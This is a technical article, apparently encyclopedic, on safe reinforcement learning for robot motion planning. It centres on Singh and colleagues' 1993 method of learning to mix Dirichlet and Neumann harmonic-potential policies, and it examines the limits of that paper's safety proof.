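# Safe reinforcement learning for robot motion planning by mixing verified policies

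## Learning robots, policies and what a safety guarantee claims

Mixing verified policies is a method in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error without causing damage as it learns. Engineers first design a few control rules for a robot and prove that each avoids collisions. The robot then learns how to combine those rules and can act only by combining them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto and colleagues described the idea with a simulated robot that learned to mix two obstacle-avoiding rules.

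### Motion planning and policies

Motion planning is the problem of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) describes the classical version, the Piano Mover's Problem. Given exact computer models of a house and a piano, the task is to work out how to move the piano from one room to another without hitting anything.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at a given moment. For a small wheeled robot on a flat floor, four numbers may be enough, two for position and two for velocity. An action is whatever the controller can command, such as an acceleration in each direction. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Someone planning how to move a piano can mostly ignore dynamics, because the piano stays put when nobody pushes it, but a car at speed has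 momentum and cannot stop at once, so its planner has to consider velocity as well as position.

A plan can be a fixed sequence of commands, such as two seconds forward and then one second left. If a wheel slips in the first second, the robot carries out the rest of the sequence from the wrong place. A policy avoids this problem because it is a rule, usually written π(s), that gives an action for every state the robot may be in. With a closed-loop policy, the robot keeps measuring its state and correcting its action as it moves.

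LaValle distinguishes feasible plans, which only have to reach the goal, from optimal plans, which reach it in the best way by some measure, such as time. Engineers can often design a feasible policy by hand for a known environment. Finding a fast one is harder, so they would like the robot to learn it.

### Why a learner tries bad actions

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, a number that the robot receives after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a run. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every tenth of a second before it reaches the goal, and 100 points if it hits a wall. In one state, close to a wall and moving towards it, the robot can brake or accelerate. The algorithm estimates the total reward that follows each action, starting from zero. On the first visit to this state, the robot happens to accelerate and crashes,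 so the algorithm moves its estimate for accelerating halfway towards the result, from 0 to −50. On the second visit, the robot brakes and reaches the goal two seconds later, losing 20 points, so the estimate for braking moves to −10. Braking now has the higher estimate, but each estimate rests on a single trial, so the algorithm also explores by picking an action at random, say one time in ten. Half of those random picks are accelerations, so the robot still hits the wall on about one visit in twenty, long after braking has gained the higher estimate.

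The algorithm in this example gets its information from crashes, so they are not malfunctions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes ordinary learners as exploring at random and repeatedly executing undesired actions. When Singh and colleagues let a simulated robot choose its accelerations freely, it hit the walls more than 200 times. Such collisions are harmless in a simulator but would soon destroy a real robot.

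Raising the penalty for crashing eventually makes crashes rarer, but the learner must still crash to discover the penalty, and other terms in the reward can still outweigh it. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such methods "safety-informed" and denies that they are safe. Kim trained two policies to steer a simulated robot through a moving crowd, one of them with an extra reward for respecting a safety condition. Each policy was tested over 500 episodes. Among 20 moving obstacles, the extra reward cut the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%, a modest improvement that falls far short of a guarantee.

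Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it has a hard guarantee, meaning that safety holds without exception both during and after training. Methods with weaker claims discourage unsafe actions or bound their probability.

### Restricting the policy class

The policy class of a learning algorithm is the set of all policies it can produce. For a neural network that outputs accelerations, the class contains one policy for every setting of the network's parameters, and many of those policies would drive the robot into a wall. Training changes the parameters and so moves from one policy in the class to another.

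One could finish training and then try to prove that the resulting policy is safe, which is difficult but sometimes possible. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) proved for each of 45 simulated systems with trained neural-network controllers that the state never leaves a certain region once inside it. Such a proof covers only the finished controller, not the hundreds or thousands of earlier versions that ran the robot during training.

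The alternative is to first choose a class of policies, Π, and verify that every policy in it keeps the robot clear of obstacles. The untrained policy, every policy tried during training and the final policy are then safe, because every setting of the learner's parameters gives a policy in Π. This holds for any learning algorithm and any reward. A badly designed reward can make the robot slow or send it round in circles, but it cannot make the robot crash.

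The argument is simple, but it requires proving a statement about every policy in Π, and Π usually has infinitely many. The best policy may also lie outside Π, in which case the robot will never find it. Singh and colleagues openly accept this limitation in exchange for the added safety. Runtime filters leave the policy class unchanged and instead check each proposed action during operation, correcting unsafe ones before they reach the motors.

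### Three ways to combine policies

A natural way to build such a class is to let the learner combine a few base policies that engineers have already designed and checked. The learner usually takes a convex combination of them, which is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose that in the current state base policy A proposes a velocity of 0.6 metres per second east and 0.2 north, while base policy B proposes 0 east and 0.8 north. If A has weight 0.75 and B has weight 0.25, the combined command is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45 east and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 north. If the two proposals are plotted as points, every convex combination lies on the line segment between them. Weights of 2 and −1 also sum to one, but they give 1.2 east and 0.4 south, which is far off the segment and much faster than either proposal. Convex combinations exclude this case because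 their weights must be non-negative.

Sending the robot such an average is called blending. With n base policies the command in state s is

w₁π₁(s) + w₂π₂(s) + … + wₙπₙ(s),

and the robot usually carries out an action that none of the base policies proposed.

A learner can instead switch between base policies, selecting one at each time step and carrying out its action unchanged. The weights may then serve as the probabilities of selecting each policy. A robot that follows A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25 at every step is switching at random, and it never executes the averaged command from the example above.

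The most cautious option is to select one base policy at the start and keep to it for the whole run. The learner then learns only which base policy does best from each starting point. If the run starts in a state that the chosen policy's proof covers, that proof already guarantees safety. Blending and step-by-step switching need a further proof, because both can take the robot along a path that no base policy would have followed on its own.

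Mixtures also differ in whether their weights are fixed or depend on the state. With two base policies and fixed weights, the learner adjusts a single number between 0 and 1 that applies in every state. If the weights depend on the state, it must learn a function instead. Singh and colleagues write the action as [1 − k(s)]π₁(s) + k(s)π₂(s), where k(s) lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the state s. The robot can then rely on one policy in open space and on the other near a corner. This class of policies is much larger and includes switching, where k(s) is always exactly 0 or 1. A proof that covers fixed weights does not necessarily cover weights that change as the robot moves.

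### Staying clear of obstacles and reaching the goal

In everyday speech, "safe" tends to mean both that the robot never hits an obstacle and that it reaches the goal. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the logical languages engineers use to write such requirements. These languages have different operators for the two properties, *always* for avoiding a region and *eventually* for reaching one.

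Neither property implies the other. A robot that stands still in an empty corner always satisfies the first and never satisfies the second. This also happens in practice. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive caution and the "freezing robot problem" among the failures of planners that work around moving people and vehicles. The two properties also fail in different ways, since a collision happens at a definite, observable moment, while a robot that has wandered for ten minutes may still arrive later.

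Singh and colleagues call a policy acceptable only if it has both properties. Many later guarantees cover only collisions, so readers should check what each paper means by "safe".

### Safe sets, invariance and certificates

The safe set is the set of states that the robot is allowed to be in. For a robot approaching a wall, it contains every state in which the robot has not reached the wall. A robot in the safe set may still be unable to avoid a crash. In Kim's example, a vehicle at distance p from a wall moves towards it at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most u metres per second every second. It needs at least v²/(2u) metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, with u = 1, that is 2 metres, so if the wall is 1 metre away, the vehicle is still in the safe set but will crash.

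Kim ran simulations with ten randomly placed obstacles. A controller that only checked whether the robot would be clear of the obstacles one or two hundredths of a second later had no collisions in 100 trials when the robot could change its velocity instantly. When the robot had inertia, the same kind of check led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit.

A safety guarantee requires a smaller set, inside the safe set, that the robot cannot leave. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every run that starts in the set always stays in it. Song and colleagues explain that if a forward invariant set contains no unsafe state, no run that starts in it ever becomes unsafe. (Kim calls this inner set the "safe set".) For the braking vehicle, the states with p ≥ v²/(2u) form such a set under the policy "brake fully whenever moving towards the wall".

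The argument about Π left open whether a learning algorithm can safely replace one policy with another in the middle of a run. It can if all the policies in the class keep the *same* set forward invariant, because each new policy then takes over in a state from which it is safe. If each policy has its own invariant set, the new one may take over in a state that its proof does not cover.

Nobody can check invariance by trying every run, since there are infinitely many. Success in tests is no substitute either: Kim points out that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next. Engineers use a certificate instead, a function of the state whose behaviour along the robot's path proves the property. For safety the certificate is a barrier function. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) defines one for systems that move in discrete steps, by three conditions. With the sign chosen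 so that positive means safe, they require of a function h that

1. h is at least 0 in every state where a run may start;
2. h is below 0 in every unsafe state;
3. whenever h is at least 0, some available action keeps it at least 0 after the next step.

When the policy is already given, the action it chooses must satisfy the third condition. Safety then follows by induction. The run starts with h at or above 0 and no step takes h below 0, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

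The same reasoning applies to the braking vehicle, although it moves continuously, and h = p − v²/(2u) is a suitable function while it approaches the wall. If the vehicle starts 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, with u = 1, then h = 3 − 2 = 1. After one second of full braking, its speed is 1 metre per second and its distance is 1.5 metres, so h = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 again. After two seconds, it stops 1 metre from the wall. Full braking keeps h constant, so the distance never reaches zero.

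The certificate for reaching a goal is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every run until the robot reaches the goal. Someone still has to find either kind of function and show that it meets its conditions in every relevant state. Kim calls it only a candidate until then.

### Verified for a stated model

All of this reasoning concerns a mathematical model of the robot, so its conclusions can be wrong for the real robot if the model is inaccurate, even when the algebra is correct. The braking example assumed u = 1. On a wet floor the brakes may achieve only half that, and the vehicle would then need 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it started 3 metres from the wall, it would hit it.

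In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of a real machine in its real surroundings. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one only if a set of assumptions holds. In 104 research papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, they counted 423 distinct assumptions behind 321 guarantees. They found that papers often underspecify the assumptions about sensing and perception. These assumptions matter for a robot because a barrier function takes the state as its input. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) notes that the barrier function's guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of that state.

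Krasowski and colleagues allow the model to be inexact as long as it is conformant, meaning that it allows for at least everything the real system can do. An engineer who knows that the brakes deliver between 0.5 and 1 can use 0.5 in the proof. The guarantee then also holds on the wet floor, but the robot has to keep twice the distance from every wall, even on dry floors.

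## 1990 to 1993: learning to mix two obstacle-avoiding policies

Singh and colleagues took both base policies from an existing method of robot control, in which the goal attracts the robot and the obstacles repel it. In its original form, the method could leave a robot stuck short of its goal. In 1990, Connolly, a co-author of the 1993 paper, had helped to fix this defect by using Laplace's equation.

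### Artificial potential fields

In the early 1980s, a program usually planned a collision-free path in advance, and the robot's controller followed it. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, objected that this planning was generally several orders of magnitude slower than the robot's response, which limited what a robot could do in cluttered and changing surroundings. Khatib moved collision avoidance into the controller, which steered the robot as if the goal were pulling it and each obstacle within a certain distance were pushing it away.

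These forces come from an artificial potential field, a function U that assigns a number to every position, like the height of a landscape. U is lowest at the goal and rises towards infinity at the surface of an obstacle. The gradient ∇U points in the direction in which U rises fastest, so a robot that moves along −∇U goes downhill. Computing the gradient at one position takes very little time. Khatib's system updated its commands to a robot arm 225 times a second, and the arm avoided moving obstacles that a vision system detected.

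The method's weakness is that attraction and repulsion can cancel. For example, a long wall might stand between the robot and a goal to the east. The goal pulls the robot east with a constant force of 1, and the wall pushes it west with a force of 1/d², where d is the distance to the wall in metres. At d = 2 the push is 0.25, so the robot advances. At d = 1 the two forces are equal and the robot stops. If it drifts to one side, the pull of the goal brings it back into line. This position is a local minimum of U, where U is lower than at all the points around it, but it is not the goal. Khatib acknowledged that this can happen in cluttered surroundings and proposed that a higher-level planner should supply intermediate goals.

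Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described further problems that they had met with CARMEL, a 125-kilogram mobile robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Dead ends, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle, were the best-known traps. A robot could also turn away from an open doorway, because the pushes from the two door posts add up to a force pointing straight back from the gap. In a narrow corridor, a sudden step in one wall made CARMEL swing from side to side until it collided.

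The swinging depends on delay. The robot takes time to register the wall and more time to turn, so its corrections come late and overshoot. Koren and Borenstein derived a condition for stable motion along the middle of a corridor:

L^(n+1) > 2nWⁿV(T + τ)f

Here L measures the width of the corridor, W is the width of the robot and V is its speed. T is the time between control updates, τ is the response time of the steering motor, and f is the strength of the repulsion relative to the attraction. The repulsion weakens with the nth power of distance. CARMEL used n = 2, so the smallest permissible L grows with the cube root of the speed, and a robot that drives twice as fast needs a corridor about 26% wider. Koren and Borenstein argued that most researchers missed such effects because they worked in simulation or with slow robots, and they abandoned potential fields.

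### Laplace's equation

Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace’s Equation*, kept the idea of moving downhill but built the landscape differently. They required the potential, φ, to satisfy Laplace's equation throughout the free space, which is the region where the robot does not touch an obstacle. In two dimensions the equation is

∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0,

and its solutions are known as harmonic functions.

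Each term measures how φ bends along one axis. At the bottom of a bowl, φ bends upwards along both axes, so both terms are positive and cannot add up to zero. If φ bends upwards along x, it must bend downwards by the same amount along y. A level point like this is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and a small nudge along y is enough to start the robot downhill again. This argument does not cover level points where both terms are zero, but a general theorem called the min-max principle excludes a minimum there too. By this theorem, a harmonic function takes its lowest and highest values only on the boundary of its region, which for a robot consists of the obstacles and the goal. Connolly and colleagues set φ to 1 on every obstacle and to 0 at the goal, which makes the goal the only minimum.

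A computer stores φ as a grid of cells. On this grid, Laplace's equation requires each free cell's value to be the average of its four neighbours' values. An average cannot be smaller than all the numbers being averaged, so either all four neighbours have the same value as the cell or at least one is lower.

Suppose no cell is flat, so every free cell has a lower neighbour, and the robot always steps to the lowest neighbour. The value falls at every step, so the robot never returns to a cell it has left. Because the grid is finite, the robot must eventually stop, and it can stop only at the goal. It never steps into a wall, because walls have the highest value on the grid.

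Connolly and colleagues found the values using Gauss–Seidel relaxation. The program goes through the free cells in turn, replaces each value with the average of its neighbours, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Wall and goal cells keep their fixed values.

For example, suppose a dead-end corridor, one cell wide, has three free cells A, B and C from left to right, with the goal to the right of C. Walls lie above and below the corridor and to the left of A. All free cells start at 1. In the first sweep, A and B do not change because all their neighbours are 1. C has two walls, B and the goal as neighbours, so it drops to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. In the second sweep, A stays at 1, B drops to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.938, and C drops to (1 + 1 + 0.938 + 0)/4 = 0.734.

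| | A | B | C | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.734 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | 0.984 | 0.930 | 0.732 | 0 |
| Final values | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.732 | 0 |

The effect of the goal spreads one cell further into the corridor with each sweep. After the third sweep, the values fall from left to right along the whole corridor, and a robot in any of the three cells will find its way out.

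C's final value is 0.268 below that of the walls, B's is 0.071 below and A's only 0.018. In a longer corridor of this kind, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with each further cell. After about 28 cells, ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent it, so the computer stores exactly 1 for every cell beyond that, and a robot there has no slope to follow. Connolly and colleagues encountered such flat regions. Their program counted them after each run, added a few bits of precision if it found any, and relaxed the grid again until every free cell had a lower neighbour. Two of their more complicated examples needed up to 80 bits per cell.

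Solving a maze on a grid of 55 by 44 cells took 639 sweeps and 74 seconds on a workstation of the time. Tracing a path then took less than a second. The solution gives a downhill direction at every position, so it works from any starting point and amounts to a closed-loop policy. But when an obstacle or the goal moves, the program has to recompute the whole grid.

Connolly and colleagues showed that adding up a separate harmonic function for each wall and door does not, in general, give a correct potential, even though the sum of two harmonic functions is also harmonic. Suppose a maze has a left door and a right door, only one of which is open, and the robot should go left to reach the left door and right to reach the right door. In a second maze, the walls are rearranged so that the passage on the robot's left leads to the right door and the passage on its right leads to the left door. The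 robot should then go the opposite way for each door. If the potential is a sum, the walls contribute the same amount whichever door is open, so opening the other door changes the slope by the same vector in both mazes, but the correct directions require opposite changes. The program therefore has to solve the equation over the entire free space at once.

### Dirichlet and Neumann policies

Laplace's equation has many solutions, and the designer selects one by specifying how φ behaves at the boundary. Connolly and colleagues used a Dirichlet boundary condition, which fixes the value of φ, and set it to 1 on the walls. Because φ is constant along a wall, its gradient there is perpendicular to the wall, so a robot moving downhill from that point heads straight away from the wall.

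A Neumann boundary condition instead fixes the slope of φ perpendicular to the wall. In robot navigation this slope is zero, so right beside the wall φ can change only along it, and the robot moves parallel to the wall.

Tarassenko, Brownlow and colleagues, in *Real-time autonomous robot navigation using VLSI neural networks*, explain Neumann paths with an electrical analogy. A sheet of conducting material has holes where the obstacles are, and a power source is connected between the robot's position and the goal. The voltage across the sheet satisfies Laplace's equation. Current cannot flow into the holes, so it flows around them, and a robot that follows a line of current cannot hit an obstacle. They planned to build the sheet as a chip containing a grid of resistors, which would be disconnected wherever there was an obstacle. The robot would compare the voltages at neighbouring points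 of the grid and move in the direction of the largest drop. They steered a real robot around static obstacles in their laboratory, using a grid simulated on a workstation.

If the closed end of the three-cell corridor stays at 1 and the goal at 0, but the side walls have Neumann instead of Dirichlet conditions, each side wall has the same value as the cell next to it. The side walls therefore drop out of the average, and each free cell is the average of the cells to its left and right. The values of A, B and C become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. This slope is the same all along the corridor, whereas the Dirichlet solution is almost flat near the closed end, so Neumann conditions require much less numerical precision in long corridors.

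If every wall has a Neumann condition, the solution needs a second fixed value besides the goal's, because holding only the goal at 0 makes the solution 0 everywhere. In the electrical analogy, the power source supplies this second value at the robot's position. The 1993 paper does not specify where Singh and colleagues placed it.

Let Φ_D be the harmonic function with Dirichlet conditions and Φ_N the one with Neumann conditions, both with their lowest value at the goal. The robot's state s consists of its position and its velocity, and ŝ stands for the position alone. The two base policies are

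π_D(s) = −∇Φ_D(ŝ) and π_N(s) = −∇Φ_N(ŝ).

The minus signs make both policies point downhill. Singh and colleagues omit them from their formulas, although they describe safe paths as descending the function.

Neither policy takes time into account. Laplace's equation involves only the geometry of the free space, not the robot's mass, speed or motor strength. The functions therefore take little computation, since a grid over two position coordinates is enough for a robot whose state has four components. But the resulting motion may be far from the fastest. Robots still use harmonic potentials, and Wang and Guo (2023), in *Hybrid and Oriented Harmonic Potentials for Safe Task Execution in Unknown Environment*, list long detours among their known defects, along with oscillation near walls and in narrow passages, similar to what Koren and Borenstein had seen with the older potential fields.

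### The mixing coefficient

With these two base policies, Singh and colleagues' formula for the action in state s becomes

[1 − k(s)]π_D(s) + k(s)π_N(s), with 0 ≤ k(s) ≤ 1.

The robot follows the Dirichlet policy at k = 0 and the Neumann policy at k = 1. Suppose a wall lies immediately south of the robot and the goal is somewhere to the east. The Dirichlet policy would move the robot one unit north, directly away from the wall, and the Neumann policy would move it one unit east, along the wall. With k = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 east and 0.75 north, so the robot moves mainly away from the wall. With k = 0.75 it is 0.75 east and 0.25 north, so the robot makes more progress along the wall but stays closer to it.

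In practice, the gradients served as reference signals for a proportional-derivative controller. This standard type of controller measures the difference between what the robot is doing and what it should be doing, then computes a command from that error and its rate of change.

The learner therefore chooses one number in each state, whereas a learner that controls the robot directly chooses two, the acceleration along each axis. The mixing learner also doesn't have to discover where the walls are or how to get to the goal, because both base policies already contain this information. It only has to learn which way of avoiding the walls is quicker at each place and speed.

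### Learning the coefficient with Q-learning

Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, had introduced four years earlier. It maintains an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each state. Here the action is a value of k, so Q(s, k) estimates the total payoff if the robot uses the mixture k for one time step and makes the best available choices from then on. After each step the algorithm makes the update

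Q(s, k) ← (1 − α)Q(s, k) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, k′)],

where R is the payoff for the step and s′ is the state that the robot has reached. The maximum is over all mixtures k′ available there. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later payoffs count.

For example, let the payoff be −1 for every time step, so that the total payoff is minus the travel time, and let γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Suppose that in some state the current estimate for k = 0.3 is −40, which means an expected 40 more steps. The robot uses this mixture for one step and arrives in a state whose best estimate is −35. This gives a new estimate of −1 − 35 = −36 for the earlier state, so the algorithm moves the old estimate halfway towards it, from −40 to −38. The robot can learn from every step without waiting for the end of the run, and good estimates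 gradually spread backwards from the goal.

Singh and colleagues stored these estimates in a small neural network, because position, velocity and k all vary continuously and a table cannot hold a value for every combination. The network had five inputs (two for position, two for velocity and one for k) and one output, the value of Q. Its hidden layer consisted of radial-basis units, each of which responds strongly to inputs near its own centre and weakly to inputs further away. An update in one state therefore mostly affects the estimates for similar states.

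The robot also has to find the k with the highest estimate in its current state, and it cannot try every value because there are infinitely many. Singh and colleagues used network inversion, which keeps the network and the four state inputs fixed and searches for the k that gives the largest output.

Early in training these estimates are poor, and with a neural network there is little assurance that they will ever be accurate. But as long as every k between 0 and 1 is safe, a bad estimate can only make the robot slow.

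### The experiments

The simulated robot was a point with a mass of one unit, and it could accelerate in any direction up to a fixed maximum. It had momentum, so it needed some distance to stop or turn. Singh and colleagues tested it in two environments, a pair of rooms joined by a corridor and a single horseshoe-shaped corridor. The task was to reach the goal region from any point in the shortest possible time without touching the walls.

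Each training trial began in a random state and ended when the robot entered the goal region. To measure progress, Singh and colleagues recorded the average travel time from a fixed set of starting locations and compared it with the times of the pure Dirichlet and pure Neumann policies. Their learning curve for the two-room environment covers about 45,000 trials.

In both environments the learned mixture soon became faster than either base policy alone. The advantage was greater in the two rooms than in the horseshoe, although the paper shows it only as curves, without percentages. The learned values of k help to explain the gain. For a robot at rest in the two-room environment, the mixture was close to the Neumann policy in the left-hand room and close to the Dirichlet policy in the right-hand room. Neither a single base policy nor a fixed k could have produced this behaviour, so the improvement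 depended on letting the weights vary with the state.

Singh and colleagues then gave Q-learning direct control of the robot's accelerations in the two-room environment. As mentioned earlier, the robot collided more than 200 times, and Q-learning needed more than 20,000 trials to match the performance that the mixture had reached in 100. But its final solution was 6% better.

The difference in speed, a factor of at least 200, is the most striking of these results. The mixture learns faster because it starts with two policies that can already reach the goal and has only one number to adjust in each state. A robot that accelerates more or less at random may wander for a long time before it first reaches the goal, and until then it has no successful run to learn from.

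The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports 200 crashes for the direct learner but no collision count for the mixture. Readers have to infer from the text that the mixture had few or none. The paper also omits the number of trials in which the direct learner's crashes occurred. If there were 20,000 trials, it crashed in about 1% of them.

The restriction accounts for the 6% difference in this environment. In every state, the mixture can produce only vectors between the two base proposals. A faster run may require something else, such as a hard turn towards the inside edge of a doorway, which the direct learner could find. Singh and colleagues warned that the designer must ensure that the restricted class contains at least one policy close to the optimum. Their two harmonic policies evidently met this condition in the two-room environment, but the paper gives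 no way to check it in advance for another environment.

### Closed-loop policies as actions

Singh and colleagues had a broader aim than faster navigation. With a few exceptions, researchers at the time gave their learning algorithms primitive actions. These are low-level actions that are available in every state, last for a single time step and don't adjust to what happens while the robot carries them out. Singh and colleagues called this restriction arbitrary and self-imposed. Mathematically, an action is anything the learner can choose, including a whole closed-loop policy that already achieves an important part of the task.

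They preferred such actions for two reasons. The designer can build hard constraints into them, so that the robot performs acceptably from the first trial and then improves. The learner may also have fewer numbers to choose than the robot has motors or directions of movement. Designing the actions takes work, but they thought the safer and much faster learning could more than justify it. They also thought reinforcement learning had an undeserved reputation for being hopelessly slow because people habitually used it to learn everything from primitive actions. They recommended using it as a "component technology" that improves on partial solutions engineers have found by analysis or experience.

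The objective need not be travel time. *Parallel Optimization of Motion Controllers via Policy Iteration*, a later paper that builds on the 1993 work, mentions that a designer could also tune harmonic controllers to optimise energy, and the controllers would still be able to reach the goal.

Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot explores a class of policies that excludes "most of the unacceptable policies", but not all of them. In an appendix, they argue that, under certain conditions, every mixture of the two policies is acceptable for a robot with no dynamical constraints, meaning that it can change its velocity at will. The robot in their simulations had a maximum acceleration, so, like the braking vehicle described earlier, it could be moving too fast to avoid a wall. For this kind of robot, they claim only that the method reduces the risk.

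## What the 1993 safety proof establishes and what it leaves out

Singh and colleagues present their safety argument in a one-paragraph appendix. They assume the robot's velocity is always exactly the mixture −(1 − k)∇Φ_D − k∇Φ_N, and argue separately that the robot never hits a wall and that it never gets stuck, whatever k the learner chooses.

### The argument in the appendix

The collision argument depends only on which way the policies point at the walls, because the robot has to reach a wall before it can cross it. At a wall, the Dirichlet policy points straight away from it and the Neumann policy points along it, so Singh and colleagues conclude that a convex combination of the two always points away from the wall.

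For the arrival argument, they imagine a surface L whose gradient at every point is the mixture of the two gradients. The robot always moves downhill on L, so it can get stuck only at a minimum, where L is level. There is no minimum if

(1 − k)∇Φ_D + k∇Φ_N ≠ 0

throughout the free space. Two non-zero vectors with non-negative weights cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions, and then only for one value of k. In components, cancellation requires

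k/(1 − k) = −[∇Φ_D]ᵢ/[∇Φ_N]ᵢ for every i.

Suppose the gradients at some point are (2, 0) and (−1, 0). Their mixture is (2 − 3k, 0), which is zero at k = 2/3. At k = 0.6 the mixture is (0.2, 0) and the robot moves slowly west, while at k = 0.7 it is (−0.1, 0) and the robot moves slowly east. If the second gradient were (−1, 0.1), no value of k would stop the robot.

Singh and colleagues offer two ways to handle this possibility. The algorithm can check for cancellation and prevent it, or a designer can ignore it because, with a computer's finite precision, the equation is extremely unlikely to hold in any state.

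They do not raise the three difficulties that follow, which come from working through their formulas.

### The missing surface

If k has the same value everywhere, L exists and equals (1 − k)Φ_D + kΦ_N. A weighted sum of harmonic functions is harmonic, so L has no minimum inside the free space. When k is below 1, L also falls as the robot moves away from any wall, so the goal is the only minimum. The conclusion is therefore more secure for a fixed k than the appendix suggests. If the gradients cancel somewhere, the robot is at a saddle point and a small disturbance will free it. Robots still use potentials with fixed weights. Wang, Guo and Guo (2025), in *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths*, add up one harmonic term for the goal and one for each obstacle, and adjust the weights before the run so that the robot passes the obstacles on the sides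 a user prefers.

The 1993 learner, however, varies k from state to state, and its gain in speed depended on this. In general L then does not exist. Take a square with sides of length 1, and let Φ_D = y, Φ_N = x and k = x. The two gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their mixture is (x, 1 − x). If a surface had this gradient, its height would change along the edges of the square as follows:

| Edge | Change in height |
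|---|---|
| South edge, going east | +0.5 |
| East edge, going north | 0 |
| North edge, going west | −0.5 |
| West edge, going south | −1 |

After one circuit the surface would have to be 1 unit lower than itself at the starting corner, which is impossible.

Mathematicians detect this with the curl of a field, which for the mixture in two dimensions is

(∂k/∂x)(∂Φ_N/∂y − ∂Φ_D/∂y) − (∂k/∂y)(∂Φ_N/∂x − ∂Φ_D/∂x).

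L can exist only if the curl is zero everywhere. That happens if k is constant, or if k changes only in the direction in which Φ_N − Φ_D changes. Training a learner to save time does not enforce either condition. The 1993 robot's k also depended on its velocity, so L could have needed two different slopes at the same position.

The collision argument does not use L, so it is unaffected. Bahati, Bena and colleagues (2025) prove a result of the same kind in *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields*. They solve Laplace's equation separately for each component of a vector field, which in general is not the gradient of any function, and use the field to restrict the velocities that a controller may command. They prove that a robot that can set its velocity directly never leaves the free space. The proof relies on the field pointing straight away from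 the obstacles at their surfaces. It does not show that the robot reaches any destination.

### Loops

Without L, a robot that never stalls may still fail to arrive. For example, the velocity (−y, x) around a circular obstacle centred on the origin is never zero outside the obstacle and never points into it, yet the robot circles forever at the same distance. This could not happen on a true surface, because a robot that always moves downhill cannot return to its starting height.

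Whether a mixture of the Dirichlet and Neumann policies can behave like this depends on the map. Φ_D and Φ_N return to their starting values after a full loop, so each must rise, or at least stop falling, somewhere along the way. Φ_D can rise only where the two base policies point more than 90° apart. For instance, with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) and k = 0.8, the velocity is (0.4, −0.8) and Φ_D rises at a rate of 0.8. These gradients would pass the check that Singh and colleagues proposed because they are not exactly opposed.

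In two dimensions, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that a run that stays in a bounded region and never comes close to a stall point must approach a loop. The loop has to encircle a stall point, an obstacle or the goal. Ruling out stall points is therefore enough if the environment has no free-standing obstacles, the goal lies against a wall, and k varies smoothly and depends only on position. The two 1993 environments appear to have had no free-standing obstacles, so loops were probably not a serious danger there.

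The theorem does not extend to three dimensions, and a robot arm with three joints already has a three-dimensional space of positions. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a runtime filter instead of a mixture. Without the filter, the robot spirals in to the goal from any starting point. The filter keeps the robot out of a sphere of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the goal. On the far side of the sphere there is a circle, about 0.92 units in radius, and a robot that gets onto it follows it forever, staying out of the sphere but never reaching the goal.

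Researchers from the same department as Singh's co-authors avoided the problem in *Parallel Optimization of Motion Controllers via Policy Iteration*. They treated the harmonic function as the voltage on a grid of resistors and let the algorithm adjust the grid's conductances instead of a mixing weight. Each cell's value is then a weighted average of its neighbours' values, with positive weights, so it cannot be lower than all of them. Every policy the algorithm tries is therefore the gradient of a potential without false minima. On a grid of 17 by 17 nodes, 400 steps brought the total travel distance to within 2.8% of the optimum, but each step took about 30 seconds on a workstation of the time.

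### Following a wall without a margin

The statement that the mixture always points away from a wall holds only for k below 1. At k = 1 the Dirichlet policy has no weight, so the robot moves exactly along the wall.

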